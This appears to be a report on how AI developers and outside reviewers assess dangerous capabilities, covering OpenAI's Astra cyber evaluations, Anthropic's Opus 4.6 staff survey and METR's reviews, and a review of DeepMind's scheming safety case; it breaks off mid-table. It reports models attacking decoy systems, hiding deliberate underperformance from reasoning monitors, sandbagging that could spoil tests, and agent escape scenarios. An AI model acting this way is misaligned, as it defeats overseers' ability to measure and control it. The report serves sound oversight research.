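Under OpenAI's framework, a model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of all severity levels in many well-defended critical systems without human intervention. A model also reaches it if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal.

OpenAI announced on 7 August 2026 that it could not rule this out for Astra, a conclusion it had reached the night before. It cited several days of internal evaluations and expert assessments but gave no scores. It immediately tightened the isolation of test environments, strengthened the encryption of the weights, extended monitoring to all uses in which Astra acted as an agent, and paused internal work that did not meet the new requirements. On 18 August OpenAI still described the evidence as "preliminary".

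OpenAI set out its evidence on 1 September, in the same post that designated Astra Critical. Astra had scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn 41 known flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, into working attacks. But in one task Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different published flaw and used that, so OpenAI built a new test set from 20 recently disclosed flaws. Astra again did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also discovered two unknown flaws.

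The strongest evidence came from attacks on real software. OpenAI's experts gave Astra a goal, the source code and standard tools, and supervised without offering ideas. According to OpenAI's system card, Astra broke out of a browser's sandbox after 29 hours. The experts then noticed that this version of the browser lacked some normal protections, so they asked Astra to adapt its attack to the official release. That took another 12 hours. Astra also went from an ordinary user's account to full control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

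Irregular, an outside security company, got more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of the company's 226 challenges based on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

OpenAI describes success against one browser and one operating system, which is little evidence for "many" hardened systems. It withholds their names because users may not yet have installed the fixes. It does not say explicitly which of the two conditions Astra met, although its plain-language summary matches the first. A strict reader could conclude that OpenAI had shown Astra to be close to Critical and possibly past it. Overestimating Astra's capabilities would lead only to more safeguards. The evidence is also of a better kind than the capture-the-flag challenges used for o3 and Deep Research,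 which OpenAI had by then retired because models had saturated them.

### How OpenAI said it met the Critical rule

The framework requires safeguards during development, but a company can meet that requirement only once it suspects the model is Critical, and by then much of the training is over. OpenAI did at least act on its suspicion before making a final determination. It had also paused some training for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident, and it held back larger training runs for future versions of Astra for longer. It restarted the large run on 28 August, after introducing new security requirements and four days before it announced that Astra was Critical.

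In the same announcement, OpenAI wrote that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm for release" and that it was still carrying out a new wave of attacks on them. The system card, published with the release two days later, describes new rounds as complete. The decision-makers, the Safety Advisory Group and OpenAI's leadership, both relied on an internal report that the card only summarises. Neither document gives the standard for "sufficient".

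The restriction on hacking functions is easier to check because OpenAI measured it. The ordinary version of Astra completed 2.4 per cent of requests to write a demonstration attack for a software flaw, compared with 92 per cent under Daybreak Blue, a programme for vetted defenders. OpenAI first gave advanced access to a small group of testers and planned to expand Daybreak later. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* described the launch version as limited to defensive tasks such as reviewing code for security.

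Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59 per cent for Sol. Four outside firms found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's severity criteria. To meet them, a jailbreak must get the model to do forbidden tasks and leave it able to do them well, so less severe ones may exist. OpenAI's own automated searches found new jailbreaks that produced help with attacks, and the company added protections against them.

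### When the model itself is the danger

For Astra, OpenAI also had to guard against the model attacking something on its own initiative. It built decoy targets into a simulated hacking test to see whether a model would break into the surrounding systems when it could not solve its task. Sol tried in 56 per cent of runs and Astra in none. Six days after the release, OpenAI added to the system card that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

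The second safeguard is a monitor that reads the model's written reasoning and its actions, and can stop a task. OpenAI concedes that the monitor may miss bad behaviour or react too late. The monitor also does not run on one of the developer interfaces, where the model cannot reason and use tools at the same time.

OpenAI's tests show that Astra can hide its intentions better than Sol. When testers told both models to give wrong answers on purpose and conceal it, a monitor that read only the reasoning caught nearly all of Sol's cases and fewer than 11 per cent of Astra's. A monitor that also had access to the model's actions did much better in some other tests, and caught every attack on the decoys. But OpenAI concluded of deliberate underperformance that "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably".

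That admission also affects the thresholds that OpenAI says Astra did not reach, Critical in biology and High in AI self-improvement. OpenAI still bases that claim on low scores, which a model could also produce by underperforming on purpose. OpenAI reports this kind of concealment only where testers had instructed the model to do it.

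## Weighing staff surveys and expert judgement when tests stop discriminating

In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 saturated most of the tests that Anthropic had used to show that its models could not do an AI researcher's job. The company instead based its determination about this model mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff.

A developer in this position can also build a harder test, as Google DeepMind and OpenAI did for hacking, but the next model may saturate that one too. METR has the same difficulty with its own tests. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Another option is to run trials with human participants, which are slow and expensive. The developer can also stop claiming that the model lacks the ability and apply stronger safeguards, as Anthropic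 did for Claude Opus 4.

Anthropic's threshold was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. It makes sense to ask staff whether a model meets it, because they know that job better than anyone outside the company and no benchmark covers parts of it such as deciding which experiment is worth running. But a survey, like any other test, is evidence that a model is below the threshold only if staff would have answered differently about a model that had crossed it.

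### From Claude Opus 4.5 to Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic first needed judgement to clear a model on AI research in November 2025, with Claude Opus 4.5. The model's scores had roughly reached the level below which tests alone could rule out the ability, so Anthropic also considered a survey of employees who used Claude heavily. In the Opus 4.6 system card, Anthropic wrote that most of its automated tests no longer provided useful evidence and that it would probably stop using them. It said its determination "rests primarily on an internal survey of Anthropic staff".

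| Test | Score that would worry Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Speeding up low-level code for AI chips | 300 times faster, about 40 hours of expert work | 427 times with an experimental set-up, less than half that with the standard one |
| Speeding up the training of a language model | 4 times faster | 34 times faster |
| Training a simulated four-legged robot | 12, about 4 hours of work | 20.96 and 21.99 on two versions |
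| Writing a new compiler | 90% of the complex checks, about 40 hours of work | 65.83% |
| Hard problems from SWE-bench Verified, a set of software faults | 50% | 21.24 out of 45, or 47% |

Opus 4.6 was still below the line on the last two tests, so the tests had not all stopped discriminating. Anthropic had reason not to rely on them, because success on a task that takes an expert 4 or even 40 hours is weak evidence of success in a job that lasts for years. In the first row, the model would have stayed below 300 with the standard set-up, but a better set-up more than doubled its score. Staff who had used Opus 4.6 only in the ordinary way may therefore have underestimated it.

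### Sixteen people and one question

The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an "L4", Anthropic's grade for an entry-level researcher, within three months. Staff were asked to assume modest improvements to its tools and scaffolding (the software that runs the model and feeds it instructions). Eleven of the 16 thought this unlikely, three thought it likely, and two thought the model could already do it.

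Anthropic then contacted the five who had not answered "unlikely". Several had given other answers that seemed inconsistent with this one, such as doubting that the model could handle a week-long task even with human help. According to Anthropic, all five had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. Anthropic reported that 0 of 16 believed the model could become a drop-in replacement.

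To its credit, Anthropic published the original split in the system card. It also reported why people doubted the model, which is more useful than the count. Several respondents thought Opus 4.6 had enough "raw power" and sometimes finished a week's work in less than a day with some guidance. But they said it lacked taste, struggled to revise its plans when it learned something new, and lost track of large codebases. Anthropic conceded that the model was in "a gray zone where clean rule-out is difficult" and expected that another model would probably cross the threshold soon.

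Five worried people out of 16 is a lot for a test of this kind. Suppose a model has crossed the threshold, but few people know how to get the best out of it, so each employee has a 10 per cent chance of noticing. If 16 employees judge independently, the chance that at least one notices is about 81 per cent (1 − 0.9¹⁶), but most would still answer "unlikely". A survey may therefore find only a minority who disagree when a model first becomes dangerous, although a badly understood question would produce the same result. Anthropic decided that respondents had misunderstood the question, and how far an outsider can trust that conclusion depends on how well Anthropic checked.

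### METR's review of the argument

METR reviewed the part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report in which the company argued that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was very low. The review began on 6 March. METR sent Anthropic a list of disagreements on 25 March, a draft on 14 April and two final versions on 27 April. The original version covered the risk report as it stood. The updated version, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), took into account corrections that METR expected Anthropic to make. METR published both in May and recommended the original.

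METR rated the main claims on three dimensions. Adequacy of information covers whether Anthropic explained its evidence clearly. Analytical rigour covers whether the reasoning supports the claim and whether Anthropic is honest about how strong that reasoning is. The third is whether METR agrees with the claim, using evidence from any source. On the first two dimensions, a claim can be "sufficient", have "significant" issues that leave the report's key conclusion standing, or have "critical" issues that would make METR significantly disagree with that conclusion. The ratings below are from the updated version.

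| Anthropic's claim | Analytical rigour | Adequacy of information | METR's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 is not at, or very close to, full automation of research in key fields | Significant issues | Sufficient | Agrees |
| This is enough to consider the risk low for now | Significant issues | Not rated | Uncertain |
| The risk of catastrophe from automated research is very low | Significant issues | Sufficient | Agrees |
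| The same would hold if all developers had similar models and practices | Sufficient | Not rated | Agrees |
| If Anthropic becomes less confident, it will need fuller risk reports | Sufficient | Not rated | Agrees |

The second row covers the step from the determination to the level of risk, the only step where METR did not agree.

METR's most damaging finding is that the lowest answer staff could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". If every respondent had privately put the chance at 40 per cent, all would have ticked that box, and Anthropic could have reported the same result. With the invented costs in the earlier worked example, a developer should apply safeguards at any probability above 5 per cent, and even a unanimous "unlikely" could not have shown that the probability was below that. METR suggested adding an option such as "<1% chance" or letting people enter any percentage.

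METR also doubted that staff can accurately judge how much a model can help. In its 2025 trial, experienced programmers believed that AI had made them about 20 per cent faster when it had made them 19 per cent slower. Because they overestimated AI's help, this result by itself makes a "no" from staff slightly more convincing. But METR especially doubted that people who had barely used a model could estimate the most that someone might get out of it, and they could easily underestimate this.

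The wording of the survey may have pushed people towards reassuring answers. Anthropic called it the "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey" and told staff at the start that it was a main input for ruling ASL 4 in or out. The crucial question was in a table about capabilities that "we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR considered the wording and the small number of respondents minor problems.

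It put the follow-up in the same category. People may feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a direct message than on a form, though METR saw no sign of strong pressure in the summaries it received. A larger problem is that Anthropic contacted only the staff whose answers implied more risk. If some of the other 11 had also misread the question, nobody would have found out, so the follow-up could lower the number of worried staff but not raise it. Anthropic could have avoided this by questioning all 16, or by adding a random few of the 11.

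The follow-up also left one answer missing. Anthropic told METR that one of the five never directly said that the threshold had not been met, but "was clearly answering something different". Yet Anthropic had written in the risk report that "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined". In the summary of the original review, METR (2026) called this a significant issue because Anthropic had counted a missing response as a negative one. It would have been accurate to say that 15 people put the chance below 50 per cent after follow-up and one did not answer directly. METR dropped the objection from the updated review because it expected Anthropic to correct the text. One answer out of 16 hardly changes the evidence, but "none" makes the result sound unanimous when one answer was missing and Anthropic had followed up with some participants.

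### Faster research without full automation

Even a perfect survey would have left a gap in the argument, because Anthropic asked whether Opus 4.6 could fully replace a researcher, while the danger the company describes comes from AI research moving too fast. METR gave the example of AI systems that write the code, run the experiments and analyse the results while people choose the overall direction. Progress could then be many times faster even though no researcher had been fully replaced.

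In the same survey, staff estimated that Opus 4.6 had raised their productivity by between 30 and 700 per cent, with a median of 100 per cent. These estimates are unreliable for the reasons METR gave, and doubling researchers' output doesn't necessarily make the whole company advance twice as fast. But they are more relevant to the threat than the answers to the question Anthropic relied on.

METR also found that Anthropic had not justified using AI research as an early warning for other fields, which assumes that dangerous automation would appear in AI research first. METR thought this assumption was probably right but wanted an explicit argument for it, such as a comparison of how models perform against experts in several fields.

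### Why METR agreed anyway

METR agreed that the risk was very low, but it would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on the evidence in the original risk report. It was persuaded by its own measurements of the model and by months of public use of Opus 4.6 without any credible report of the model automating a dangerous field of science. Anthropic had also privately shared examples of the model's mistakes and data on how staff used it, which helped, but METR still needed the outside evidence.

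METR recorded no critical issues, but it explained that without outside evidence it would have asked for much more information and rated some issues critical if the answers had not been good enough. A "significant" rating in the table may therefore mean that the argument failed and outside evidence supported the conclusion instead.

The outside evidence also came too late to justify the release, although months of harmless public use can show in May that Anthropic's February decision was right. A developer cannot plan to rely on this kind of evidence, because if the model had been dangerous, the public would have found out by using it.

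### A sound release from a failing process

Zvi Mowshowitz had reached a similar view soon after the release. He thought Anthropic was right to release Opus 4.6 under ASL-3, because the model was slightly past the company's marks in some respects and short of them in others. But he thought the process was breaking down and was not on track to give the right answer for Claude Opus 5. He asked how many people would have had to say yes to compel Anthropic to act. He also objected to the 50 per cent line, because he thought someone who sees a 10 per cent chance that a model has crossed the threshold has not ruled it out.

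Anthropic's rules support him on this, because they still put the burden of proof on the company. Nine months earlier, Anthropic had applied the stricter safeguards to Opus 4 because it had doubts about the model. It admitted similar doubts about Opus 4.6 but determined that the model was below the threshold. Anthropic gave no reason for treating the two models differently.

Peter Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, went further and argued that Anthropic's original commitments would probably have required it to halt development for a time. The policy in force at the release required less. If the model had crossed this threshold, Anthropic would have had to apply the ASL-3 Security Standard, which it already applied to its top models, and make a written case that it had identified and reduced the risks from models pursuing harmful goals. By 11 February, Anthropic had a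 report on much the same subject, the risk that Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work, and METR (2026) reviewed that report too. The cautious answer would therefore probably have been little extra burden for Anthropic, which makes it harder to see why the company did not give it.

### What METR found in the autumn

METR published its next review of a risk report on 20 October 2026. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined Anthropic's August argument that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting on harmful aims of their own. They described their work as relatively lightweight, and it did not cover automated research. A heading by Zvi that seems to refer to this review reads "METR Questions Risk Report Methodology But Affirms Risk is Low".

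On 5 November, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, this time from the models Anthropic had on 15 July. But it thought those models might plausibly have crossed the company's early warning threshold by then.

By this time Anthropic was arguing about acceleration, as METR had said it should. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in August the company told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just under 2. It thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". The public version left out some of this doubt, as with the missing survey answer. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid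 slowdown calls, research group says* reports METR's judgement that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

METR published a longer study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on the same day. Its researchers spent about 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewed about 15 key staff. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them. The estimate relies heavily on an index that Anthropic compiles from many benchmarks. The index had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

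A factor of 2 is well inside that interval, so the index cannot show whether Anthropic was above or below it. METR thought AI probably accounted for most of the extra speed. If it accounted for two-thirds of the extra 0.9, for instance, AI's own contribution would be a factor of 1.6, which is below 2. Anthropic had swapped a question about replacing researchers for one it could partly measure, but the answer still depended on judgement.

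The surveys had changed as well. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes informal Slack polls alongside the interviews. Staff who used the most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. Because people could give a number, the polls avoided the problem of a lowest option that runs from 0 to 50 per cent. But they were much less rigorous than the larger, neutrally worded survey that METR had recommended in the spring.

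A twelvefold gain per person is also hard to reconcile with a company that moves twice as fast. Staff may have been thinking only of the tasks they give to AI. If AI makes half of a job 12 times faster and doesn't speed up the other half, the whole job goes only about 1.8 times faster. Or staff may have overestimated the gain. METR called the self-reports "challenging to interpret" and used them only as support for the benchmark trend, which seems the right weight to give them.

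Others have tried to check such reports against what people do. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, started from Anthropic's statement that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Assuming the code was no worse or wordier, he calculated that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' effective output. Some of his colleagues disagreed, and his assumption about the code is a large one, since AI can produce a lot of code nobody needs. In a separate survey, METR (2026) asked people how much more value they produced with AI, what they spent on AI tools, and how much they would have to be paid to give them up. Someone who claims a twofold gain but would give up the tools for very little has probably exaggerated.

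### What METR could see and what it could publish

For the February risk report, Anthropic gave METR far more than it gave the public: an internal review, results from monitoring for signs of acceleration, the survey questions and summaries of the follow-up conversations. METR needed this access to learn how Anthropic had titled and worded the survey, and that one answer was missing. The 50 per cent line was already public, so Mowshowitz could object to it soon after the release.

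In return, METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement. Anthropic could redact sensitive information or veto publication, but did neither. It also let METR say publicly throughout that a review was under way, so outsiders would have noticed if none had been published. METR said it wanted to move towards an arrangement without the veto.

| Review | What METR saw | Anthropic's control over publication | Redactions |
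|---|---|---|---|
| Automated research, February report (May 2026) | Supplementary documents, survey questions, summaries of follow-ups | Veto and redaction | None |
| Misalignment, August report (October 2026) | The internal version of the report | Veto and redaction | None |
| Acceleration study (November 2026) | Internal data, scores of unreleased models, staff interviews | Redaction of any non-public information | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

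The table shows a trade-off between access and disclosure. METR had the most access in November but could publish the least of its evidence. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR gave Anthropic a study of about 100 pages, and he took METR to be implying that its full case was stronger than the one it could publish. METR could at least disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material.

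Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that explaining what drives the speed-up would give others "a roadmap" for going faster. The argument is serious because faster progress elsewhere would add to the risk METR was measuring. McCandlish is also Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, one of the two people who decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of where it stood in relation to its policy.

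Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that critics doubt METR can act as a check on Anthropic when it depends on the company's cooperation. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, but AI companies give it access to their models and free use of them, and could withdraw both. METR's published reviews are some evidence of its independence, since it called Anthropic's case inadequate in May and the company's public report an understatement in November. However, they don't show what a reviewer with a legal right to the data would have found.

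Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can also request an outside review of a risk report without depending on the company's executives. Zvi (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Trust had not done so for the August report, and thought it should next time.

### Questions to ask of any conclusion based on judgement

The Opus 4.6 survey suggests that an outsider should look for who the developer asked, what answers respondents could give, what happened to those who disagreed, and whether any outside evidence supports the result. The same checks apply to expert panels, which Anthropic used to decide whether Opus 4.6 could substantially help a state with moderate resources build biological weapons. The automated tests for that threshold were largely saturated too.

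In one trial, people who used the model to plan a creative biology project did about twice as well as those who did not. Anthropic still classified the model as below the threshold, partly because experts had not "broadly judged" any single plan to be highly creative or likely to succeed. Specialists who tested the model directly found it helpful for brainstorming and summarising research, but not consistently useful for new ideas.

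On the first question, this is better evidence than the staff survey, because the judges were specialists in the field and assessed actual plans instead of forecasting what a model might do after three months of improvements. It is less clear which of their possible answers would have counted against the model, because Anthropic does not say how creative a plan had to be, or how likely to succeed.

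The word "broadly" leaves the third question open, because it could mean that every expert rejected every plan or that a minority thought one would work. For a weapon that could kill thousands of people, even one well-informed expert who thought so would matter, so readers need to know how many did and what the others said in reply. Anthropic could publish those numbers without describing the plans.

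The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had also tested Opus 4.6, but the public did not see its results. Months of uneventful public use helped to persuade METR about automated research, but they would be much less reassuring here, because a state weapons programme would have strong reason to hide its use of the model.

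## Assessing a written safety argument from outside

METR could read some of Anthropic's internal documents and question the company, but most outsiders have only the published text, so they depend on the developer to write down its reasoning clearly. If the developer only lists results, they have to guess which conclusion each result supports. In a safety case, the developer divides its main conclusion into smaller claims, gives the evidence for each, and states the conditions under which the argument would fail. Readers who distrust a test can then see which claim depends on it and whether the main conclusion still holds without it. The developer also has to describe the setting, because the argument concerns deployment "in a given context" (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026).

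In May 2025, Google DeepMind published a paper by Mary Phuong and colleagues arguing that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm through scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that the developers did not intend. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) examined the argument from outside and found important gaps in it.

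### Google DeepMind's argument about Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google DeepMind argued that a model with bad goals would need both stealth and situational awareness to cause severe harm, and that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of them. Stealth is the ability to act without overseers noticing. Situational awareness includes the model knowing facts about itself and its deployment and being able to use them. Because this is an inability argument, Google DeepMind did not have to show that the model's goals were good.

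| Claim | Google DeepMind's support | The reviewers' main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Severe harm would take the stealth of a top human expert | People under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, and AI would be overseen at least as well | Ordinary oversight has failed before, and oversight of AI may be weaker |
| It would also take basic situational awareness | Expert consensus, with two cited works | The works show that awareness matters, not how much is needed |
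| Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks that stealth | Five tests, some with human comparisons | Only two of the tests are informative |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks that awareness | Eleven tests | Nine of them test almost the same thing |

If the harm requires both abilities and the model lacks at least one, the model cannot cause the harm. This reasoning is valid, so a critic has to dispute one of the claims in the table.

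Having two ways to be right can make the conclusion much safer. Suppose that, despite the tests, there is a 10 per cent chance that the model has the stealth and a 10 per cent chance that it has the awareness. If the two are unrelated, the chance that it has both is only 1 per cent. But a model that underperformed on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging, would spoil both sets of tests at once, and the chance that it has both could then be as high as 10 per cent. (The numbers are invented.)

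Google used a shorter version of the argument in its technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025), writing that the risk of severe harm was low because the models had limited situational awareness. It also reported that an outside group found Gemini 2.5 Pro about as capable of scheming as other models, but not capable enough of it to cause catastrophic harm.

### What the argument was for, and what it covered

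The six reviewers each spent about a day a week on the project for three months, or roughly four person-months altogether. They came from the Arcadia Impact AI Governance Taskforce, City St George's, University of London, and SaferAI, and some had not worked on safety cases before. Google DeepMind clarified its main claim before they started and could comment on a draft, but was otherwise not involved. The reviewers used Assurance 2.0, a method for building and checking safety cases, and deliberately tried to show that the system was unsafe, to counter the bias of people who write a case for their own product. This approach was bound to find faults, so the review should be judged by how serious they are.

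The reviewers first asked what decision the argument was meant to support, and could not tell whether Google DeepMind had used it in the release decision. Google cites the safety case in the Gemini 2.5 Pro model card, but its September 2025 framework describes its approach to misalignment as exploratory. The reviewers each listed what the company might have wanted from the paper, which produced 14 possible purposes, from supporting a deployment decision to heading off regulation. The citation suggests that Google wanted readers to count the argument in the model's favour. It doesn't show that anyone relied on the argument before approving the release, and the paper came out after Google had published its first card for the model. Google DeepMind stated most of the argument but not how it was connected to the release.

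The reviewers next had to define the property that the argument was supposed to establish. Google DeepMind had not defined "severe harm" in the paper. Elsewhere it had described such harm as incidents "consequential enough to significantly harm humanity" and said that society should decide the threshold. The reviewers objected that, without an agreed threshold, the company has to say what it means by the term. They used New York law and a British government scale to define severe harm as a single incident that causes losses above $1 billion, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties.

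The main claim was also broader than the discussion in the paper's text. In its diagram, Google DeepMind claimed that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned", but in the text it mostly discussed harm through scheming. The reviewers understood the broad wording to be intentional, because the company assumed that oversight would stop severe harm whether or not the model was scheming. An argument about scheming cannot support the broader claim without much more evidence about oversight.

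Google DeepMind did not specify what system it was assessing either. It could have meant the model alone, or the model with its tools, memory and monitors. The reviewers wrote their own description of the system, with 11 components, including the people who assign tasks and approve the results. They wrote that the company's tests covered only one component, the language model. That is a little harsh, since in the awareness tests the model worked as an agent on a Linux computer with access to files. But a company can give a model knowledge it would otherwise have to work out, for example by putting internal documents in its instructions, and the tests did not cover this.

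The setting was just as unclear, because the company wrote that the argument applied to "internal deployment", which could mean use by some researchers at Google DeepMind or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees, including those who maintain Android, Chrome and Gmail. A reader needs to know which, because a model with access to Android's update system could do far more damage than one confined to a research team.

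Google DeepMind expected the argument to hold for immediate successors within four months, but named no measurable condition under which it would stop holding sooner. The reviewers pointed out that the company was trying to make its models better at planning and at understanding their situation, because customers want those abilities. Its ordinary product work could therefore invalidate the argument. The review appeared about 11 months after the paper, well after the four months had passed. Outside reviewers who start from a published paper and work part-time will probably be too late to influence a release.

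### Other routes to harm

The reviewers then made their own list of ways an internally deployed model could cause severe harm, to see whether all of them required stealth and awareness. In one, a model that helps write monitoring software leaves a blind spot, and a more capable successor later exploits it. The reviewers thought this would need some awareness but not expert stealth, because AI can produce more code than people can check carefully. They rated its plausibility as low to moderate, but rising.

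Another route to harm starts with human error. A researcher tests an agent in an environment with unrestricted internet access and an account that has too many permissions, and the agent copies passwords to a computer outside the company. Stealth and awareness would help the agent but aren't necessary, so this could happen even if Google DeepMind's tests were entirely accurate. The reviewers called this scenario moderately plausible.

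These ratings are judgements about imagined cases, not measurements. But three months after the review appeared, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that the incident showed why it should not rely on sandboxing alone. The break-in makes the second route look more realistic, but it does not show that such an escape would cause harm as severe as the reviewers had in mind.

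### CrowdStrike, Knight Capital and the need for stealth

Two reviewers checked the logic claim by claim, each taking one branch of the argument and then criticising the other's work. They listed 20 objections, ten of which Google DeepMind had already raised itself. For example, it had noted that AI systems may act too fast for human overseers and that companies may supervise them less closely to save money. It wrote that these problems were important but that its conclusion would hold for the near future. It did not estimate the remaining risk or explain why that risk was acceptable.

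The most contested premise is that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. Google DeepMind used it to argue that a model under similar oversight would need the stealth of a top human expert. According to the reviewers, the company promised "threat modelling and examples" to support the premise but gave only a short paragraph asserting that oversight had historically stopped all but the most skilled saboteurs.

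The reviewers answered with two corporate accidents. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty configuration update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. The reviewers put the losses in Britain alone at $2 billion or more, but the article they cite gives "up to £2.3bn", which is a high estimate. On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the company over $460 million.

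Knight Capital's $460 million loss is not a counterexample under the reviewers' own definition, which sets a minimum of $1 billion. It does illustrate how much an automated system can do before anyone stops it.

The CrowdStrike outage passes the $1 billion threshold even if the British estimate is double the true figure. It refutes the premise as Google DeepMind worded it, since ordinary oversight let through a change that caused severe harm as the reviewers define it. It is weaker evidence about scheming, because CrowdStrike's staff were not trying to hide anything, and we can't infer from one accident how often someone trying to cause damage would get a harmful change approved. Still, a saboteur could submit the same change and call it a mistake. That would take some skill, mostly in finding a fault the checks would miss, but probably not the stealth of a top human expert.

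The example also depends on the definition of severe harm. If the term means significantly harming humanity, an expensive outage that engineers could repair may not count. Google DeepMind could have avoided this dispute by defining the term.

The reviewers mention a better example only briefly, in an appendix. In 2008, the French bank Société Générale lost nearly €5 billion, several times the reviewers' minimum, on positions that one of its traders had deliberately concealed from it. Google DeepMind had made an exception for the most skilled people, and it could reply that he was unusually good at evading controls. But he was one trader at one bank, which suggests the company had set the required level of stealth too high.

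### How much the tests support the conclusion

To weigh the tests, the reviewers asked whether Gemini was more likely to score low if it lacked an ability than if it had it. They decided not to put numbers on this because the estimates would have been too subjective and the tests overlapped. They said the exercise helped them think but that its outputs were not directly useful.

The reviewers concluded that the results moderately supported the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not reliably do these particular tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked the abilities that would matter in real use. Two of the stealth tests were informative. One required the model to cover its tracks, and the other required it to get forbidden material past a monitor. In a third, models swayed people's decisions without detection 35 to 56 per cent of the time, which, if anything, counts slightly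 against the claim. Nine of the 11 awareness tests depended on the model noticing that it had to change a configuration file to finish a task, and the reviewers thought the 11 amounted to about three distinct tests.

Sandbagging is a particular problem for the awareness tests, because a model that knew it was being tested and failed on purpose would have the ability that its score seemed to rule out. Google DeepMind listed sandbagging as a limitation, but the reviewers found no countermeasure.

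The reviewers also objected more generally that engineers in other industries may have to show that a catastrophic failure has a probability of around one in a billion, and that nobody can do this just by observing how a system behaves. Even if every trial were independent and realistic, it would take about three billion trials without a failure to show with 95 per cent confidence that the probability was below one in a billion. No developer's inability argument would meet this standard, however good its tests. The standard is reasonable for a system that could kill thousands of people, but it is little help in judging whether Google DeepMind's argument was better or worse than anyone else's.

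The reviewers therefore wanted evidence about the company as well as the model, such as how the company controls updates and who can stop a release. A result for one version may not hold for the next. In Google's documents, for example, the model card's statement about the alert threshold concerned version 03-25, while the outside group tested version 05-06.

The reviewers argued that Google DeepMind had not justified the strong form of its conclusion about Gemini 2.5 Pro, but they did not claim that the model was dangerous. A narrower conclusion, that the model was unlikely to cause severe harm by scheming in the next few months, fits the evidence much better, and the outside group's findings also support it.

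The reviewers also called Google DeepMind's argument clear and its tests thoughtful, praised the company for making the tests public, and found it unusually open about its assumptions and weaknesses. They could find so many faults partly because the company had published so much of its reasoning. A developer that publishes only its conclusion gives critics far less to examine. The reviewers worried that their criticism might discourage companies from publishing safety cases, and wrote that the gaps reflected the state of the field.

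### OpenAI's proposal for training runs

OpenAI proposed on 28 September 2026 to apply this kind of argument much earlier than release. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says that structured safety documentation "should be required before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning training run". In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for good results. A capable model can already do damage at this stage if it escapes from its test environment. Buhl and colleagues had argued in 2024 that developers should be able to explain why a system is safe enough both to develop, which includes training, and to deploy.

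OpenAI called safety cases "an aspirational north star" and did not promise that every document would be a full one. It doubted that safety cases could be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings complexity that is hard to foresee. According to The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not internal or external deployment.

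The documentation would explain how the training discourages bad behaviour and how OpenAI contains and monitors the model. The company also wants to keep tamper-proof records of agents' activity. It wants to prevent automated graders from seeing a model's written reasoning, so that the model does not learn to evade the monitors that read it. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, by the journalist 卜, gives a fuller account of how the company would approve a run. The table draws on both reports.

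| Stage | What OpenAI would write down | What the reports leave to its judgement |
|---|---|---|
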